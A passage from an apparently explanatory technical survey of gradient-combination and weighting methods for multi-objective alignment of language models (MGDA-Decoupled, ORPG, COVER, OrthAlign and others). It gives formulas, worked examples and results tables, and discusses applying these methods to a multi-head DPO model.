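$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k \ge 0}\ \Big\|\sum_i c_i g_i\Big\|, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) explain in *MGDA-DECOUPLED* that this is equivalent to finding the direction that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives. In the example, the weights are 0.23 for helpfulness and 0.77 for honesty. The resulting step, $(0.15, 0.77)$, reduces both losses at the same rate.

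MGDA's weakness is that it gives more weight to objectives with short gradients. An objective that has nearly converged has a very short gradient, so it gets most of the weight and the combined update becomes very small, even if another objective is far from converging. This may explain MGDA's poor results in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. With MGDA, mathematical accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell 0.42 below its peak, the largest drop of any method. In the instruction-following test, helpfulness reached its maximum of 1.00, but the model followed only 54% of the specific instructions, compared with 69% when the objectives had equal weights.

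One remedy is to scale every gradient to the same length before choosing the weights, but this ignores how much each objective still has to learn. MGDA-Decoupled, the method that Vári-Kakas and colleagues released in April 2026, instead divides each gradient by its loss $\mathcal{L}_i$:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k \ge 0}\ \Big\|\sum_i c_i \frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|, \qquad \text{update direction} = \sum_i c_i g_i$$

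MGDA-Decoupled gives an objective more weight when its loss is large compared with its gradient, which suggests that the objective is far from its optimum. In a two-parameter test problem where both objectives had the same optimum, MGDA-Decoupled reached it in 265 steps. Equal weights took 1,201 steps, and plain MGDA stalled.

However, MGDA-Decoupled computes the weights from scaled gradients but applies them to the unscaled gradients, so it loses MGDA's guarantee that no objective gets worse. The table shows how quickly each loss in the example would fall at first, per unit of learning rate. A negative number means the loss rises.

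| Method | Step | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | (1.5, 0.5) | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| PCGrad, averaged | (1.0, 1.5) | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, losses 0.6 and 0.3 | (1.0, 0.6) | 4.0 | −0.4 |

In this example, the guarantee fails once the helpfulness loss exceeds about 1.6 times the honesty loss. All DPO losses start at 0.69, so MGDA-Decoupled begins with the same weights as MGDA and diverges from it only when the losses differ.

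Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method with DPO on UltraFeedback, using separate preference pairs for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and had GPT-4o compare the outputs with the highest-rated responses in the dataset. They measured the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

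MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall net win rate by 2.3 points on Gemma and 4.7 on Qwen. It beat equal weights on every objective in both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points, which may be too small to matter in practice. The significance tests don't cover this lead, because they compare each method with the starting model rather than with equal weights.

The researchers suggest that the objectives conflicted too little for the method to help much. The four sets of pairs came from the same responses and overlapped heavily, and some of the objectives were closely related.

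### Gradients that agree but differ in length

Even when two gradients point in compatible directions, the larger one can dominate their sum. PCGrad does not change such gradients. ORPG (objective-wise reconciled policy gradient), a reinforcement learning method that Fang and colleagues released in September 2026, rebalances them. It computes a separate policy gradient for each of two rewards.

When the gradients agree, ORPG forms a second version of their sum in which each gradient's length becomes its square root. It scales this version, $b$, to the length of the ordinary sum, $s$, and mixes the two:

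$$z = (1-\kappa)\,s + \kappa\,b, \qquad \kappa = 0.25\,\cos(g_1, g_2)$$

Finally, it rescales $z$ to the length of $s$.

Suppose the gradients have lengths of 4 and 1 and a cosine of 0.5. The ordinary sum combines their directions in a ratio of 4 to 1, while $b$ uses a ratio of 2 to 1. With $\kappa = 0.125$, the final ratio is about 3.6 to 1, and the update turns by only about one degree. If the cosine is zero, ORPG leaves the update unchanged. It would therefore have had almost no effect in Rao and Rachuri's experiment, despite the large difference in length between the image and text gradients.

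When the gradients conflict, ORPG uses PCGrad if both objectives matter equally. If one has priority, ORPG leaves its gradient unchanged and projects only the other one. In the example, giving helpfulness priority produces an average step of $(2, 0.5)$, which increases the honesty loss faster than the ordinary average does. The rule therefore protects only the objective with priority.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on rewards for usefulness and harmlessness. The table shows average scores on three datasets, with standard deviations over three training runs:

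| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---:|---:|
| GDPO | 5.174 ± 0.005 | 6.435 ± 0.047 |
| Sum of separate gradients | 5.193 ± 0.073 | 6.695 ± 0.085 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 ± 0.062 | 6.710 ± 0.032 |
| ORPG without conflict rule | 5.563 ± 0.0006 | 6.859 ± 0.001 |
| Full ORPG | 5.589 ± 0.0004 | 6.904 ± 0.001 |

The gradients never conflicted in the runs with the plain sum or PCGrad, so those two methods made the same updates. The small differences between their scores must be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't test how well PCGrad handles conflict.

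Almost all of ORPG's gain came from rebalancing compatible gradients, which is surprising because the formula changes each update so little. The standard deviations are also unusually small. On one dataset, the harmlessness scores of three separately trained ORPG models varied by 0.0002, while three evaluations of the same untrained model varied by 0.004.

One possible explanation is that ORPG taught the models to give very similar answers that the reward models score highly. The same reward models guided the training and scored the results, so confirming the improvement would require a different judge.

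In mathematics, where correct answers had priority over short ones, ORPG raised accuracy from 65.5% to 66.7% and cut the average response from 3,165 to 2,554 tokens. The three outside baselines wrote much shorter answers but scored 59% to 61%.

Most of this advantage did not come from combining the gradients differently. A plain sum of the two gradients reached 66.0% accuracy with even shorter answers, and its overall balance of accuracy and length was slightly better than ORPG's. It still compared lengths only among correct answers, so wrong answers earned no reward for being short.

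When two gradients have equal length, PCGrad, MGDA and ORPG all produce an update in the same direction as their sum. PCGrad scales both gradients by the same factor, MGDA gives each a weight of one half, and ORPG returns the sum. With two objectives, these methods mainly correct for a difference in gradient length. They cannot resolve a conflict between gradients that point in exactly opposite directions, because no step helps both objectives.

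### Changing the weights during training

COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang propose, adjusts the training weights without computing a separate gradient for each objective. It relies on their covariance law, which predicts whether an update will raise or lower an objective's reward. In each batch, COVER measures the covariance $c_m$ between the reward for objective $m$ and the weight that the update gives each response. It keeps a running average, $\bar c_m$, and raises the objective's weight when this average is below a target $c_m^*$:

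$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m \exp\big(\eta\,\max(0,\ c_m^* - \bar c_m)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the weight grows. If every covariance meets its target, the weights stay the same. A positive target lets COVER act before the covariance turns negative.

The table shows the effect of different targets for accuracy on MATH-500, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. The drop is the difference between peak and final accuracy.

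| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33% | 0.358 ± 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 ± 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 ± 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 ± 0.027 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 ± 0.042 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest target raised accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. Training on accuracy alone had reached 0.535, so COVER recovered a little over two fifths of the accuracy lost in joint training.

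At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER increased the weight on accuracy at every step. A fixed schedule that gradually raised this weight might work equally well. Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights only on instruction following. The model trained with COVER scored lower on helpfulness but followed 71% of the specific instructions, compared with 68% for the model trained with weights fixed at COVER's averages.

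The gain on MATH-500 also depended on the training algorithm. With GRPO, COVER did no better than equal weights.

COVER failed on summarization, where coverage of the reference summary fell to 0.053, compared with 0.054 for equal weights. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, but its weight had risen only from 33% to 35% by then. In programming, where the decline was gradual, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but again with less conciseness.

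The target was no easier to choose at larger scale. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but the higher targets gave unstable results.

Another method, SA-MRPO, sets the weights by how much each reward can still improve (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*). It multiplies each objective's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the objective's average reward as a fraction of the possible range and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect. With $\gamma = 1$, the multiplier is 0.05 for a format reward at 95% of its range and 0.60 for a correctness reward at 40%. If the original weights were equal, correctness then counts 12 times as much as format.

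SA-MRPO's weighting rule is nearly the opposite of MGDA's, which tends to favor an objective that has almost converged. In mathematics, SA-MRPO gave more correct answers than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. But the rule does not prevent a nearly mastered objective from getting worse again, and it can keep giving weight to an objective the model cannot improve.

### Keeping updates in separate directions

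OrthAlign takes a different approach and limits where in each weight matrix a new objective can make changes. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, train the objectives one after another, usually starting with harmlessness. They then break the harmlessness adapter's change to each weight matrix into simple parts, using singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

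Each part measures the layer's input along the direction $v_i$ and changes its output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ account for most of the adapter's effect. OrthAlign selects some of the directions $u_i$ with little or no effect, collects them in a matrix $\hat U$, and projects the updates for the next objective onto them:

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \hat U \hat U^\top\,\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

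For example, suppose a layer has two outputs and harmlessness training changed only the first. If a helpfulness update would change the outputs by $(3, 4)$, OrthAlign reduces the change to $(0, 4)$.

To decide how many directions to allow, OrthAlign strengthens the weak parts of the adapter and measures the effect on the harmlessness reward. It then allows the largest number of directions that preserves at least a set fraction of this reward, two thirds by default.

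Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The helpfulness and truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses to dangerous requests, the win rate for helpfulness, and the score on TruthfulQA, a factual test.

| Model and method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3: start | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
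| Llama 3: DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3: soup | 56.2 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3: OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Mistral: start | 20.2 | 26.8 | 43.0 |
| Mistral: DPO | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 |
| Mistral: soup | 34.2 | 71.9 | 61.1 |
| Mistral: OrthAlign | 78.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 |

OrthAlign's main benefit over ordinary DPO was much higher harmlessness, while helpfulness and truthfulness were similar. Its lead over the strongest baseline, a method that selects better training pairs, was smaller. On Llama 3, the three scores averaged 75.2 for OrthAlign and 72.1 for that baseline.

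The projection also improved other methods. In a test with two objectives, adding it to MODPO raised harmlessness from 48.5% to 79.3% and the helpfulness win rate from 68.0% to 71.0%.

Making updates orthogonal did not fully prevent them from interfering with each other. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, its helpfulness win rate was 61.9%, compared with 77.2% for a model trained only on helpfulness. In another test, raising the number of allowed directions from 12 to 26 lowered harmlessness from 93.8% to 81.3%, even though all of those directions were supposed to be orthogonal to the important ones.

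This is not surprising in a network with many layers, because the projection controls which outputs of one layer an update can change, but later layers combine those outputs in nonlinear ways. The published proof does not rule out such damage, because it limits how much the harmlessness score can rise, while the concern is how far it might fall.

Li (2026), in *One Domain, Many Tongues*, compared a geometric constraint with a constraint on the model's behavior. The experiment used image and language data rather than human preferences. One adapter learned to answer questions in English about satellite images, and another learned Spanish and Vietnamese from text alone. The combined model then had to answer questions in those two languages about the images.

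Li's method, MODL, trains the adapters together and adds a penalty when they use similar directions. Unlike OrthAlign's projection, the penalty covers both the inputs that the adapters respond to and the outputs they change. The alternative, FIC, instead penalizes any difference between the next-token distributions with one adapter active and with both active, measured on that one adapter's training data.

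The table shows averages over three runs, as percentages. An image answer counts only if it is correct and in the right language. The last two columns show scores for reading comprehension without images.

| Model | Images: Spanish | Images: Vietnamese | Text: Spanish | Text: Vietnamese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 32.4 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Joint training | 13.9 | 7.9 | 29.4 | 27.2 |
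| FIC | 5.2 | 3.5 | 49.7 | 38.8 |
| MODL | 58.2 | 59.4 | 67.9 | 56.2 |

The geometric penalty clearly worked better here, although Li had predicted the opposite in the preregistered plan. FIC restored some of the lost reading ability, but the model usually answered image questions in English. FIC checks behavior only on the two kinds of training data, and neither includes image questions in Spanish or Vietnamese.

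Li also found that starting the adapters in orthogonal directions without keeping them apart during training did not work. Li cites earlier text-only research in which strict orthogonality was not enough to combine adapters successfully.

The two skills in this experiment are compatible, since a correct answer can also be in Spanish. When objectives conflict, separate directions could help a model retain both behaviors, but it would still need a way to choose between them.

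### Adding a remedy to a model with several heads

None of these papers tests its method on a model with several output heads, but PCGrad, MGDA and MGDA-Decoupled would work on one without changes to their formulas. MAH-DPO already groups each batch by objective, so the program could compute a backbone gradient for each group and combine these gradients with one of the three methods, while each head would keep its own gradient. MGDA-Decoupled is the closest match because it already uses separate DPO losses. ORPG's rule could combine two DPO gradients in the same way, but Fang and colleagues have not worked out a complete version for three or more objectives.

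The PCGrad calculation should leave out the heads' parameters. The gradients of different heads never overlap, so including them would make each gradient longer without changing the dot product. PCGrad would then remove too little of the conflict in the backbone. The main drawback is memory use, since the program has to store one backbone gradient per objective. For Qwen2.5-7B, each gradient takes about 14 GB at 16 bits.

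The benefit for helpfulness and honesty would probably be small. Their pairs come from the same dataset and use the same loss, so their gradients may have similar lengths. The earlier estimate for a shared batch gives a cosine of about 0.52 between the gradients. If so, PCGrad would leave them unchanged. On the conflicting pairs alone, the gradients would be almost opposite, leaving little room to improve both objectives.

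The five-head model would be a more useful test because the DPO loss sums over tokens, so long mathematical solutions may produce much larger gradients than the human-values pairs do.

Changing the weights $\alpha_i$ during training is also easy in a model with several heads. One rule for doing this, GroupDRO, gives more weight to objectives with higher losses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested it on their single-head models, and it beat equal weights in only three of eight comparisons.

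COVER would need changes to work with DPO, because it relies on rewards for responses that the model generates during training, and DPO does not use these. Even with reinforcement learning, COVER would miss conflicts in the backbone, because the covariance law does not reveal them when each head trains only on its own reward.

OrthAlign could help a developer add an objective to a finished multi-head model. The developer could train a new head and limit the backbone updates to directions that earlier training used least. This should disturb the existing heads less than unrestricted training, but the developer would still have to test them again. Li's penalty requires a separate adapter for each objective, so it suits adapter-based designs better than MAH-DPO's single backbone.
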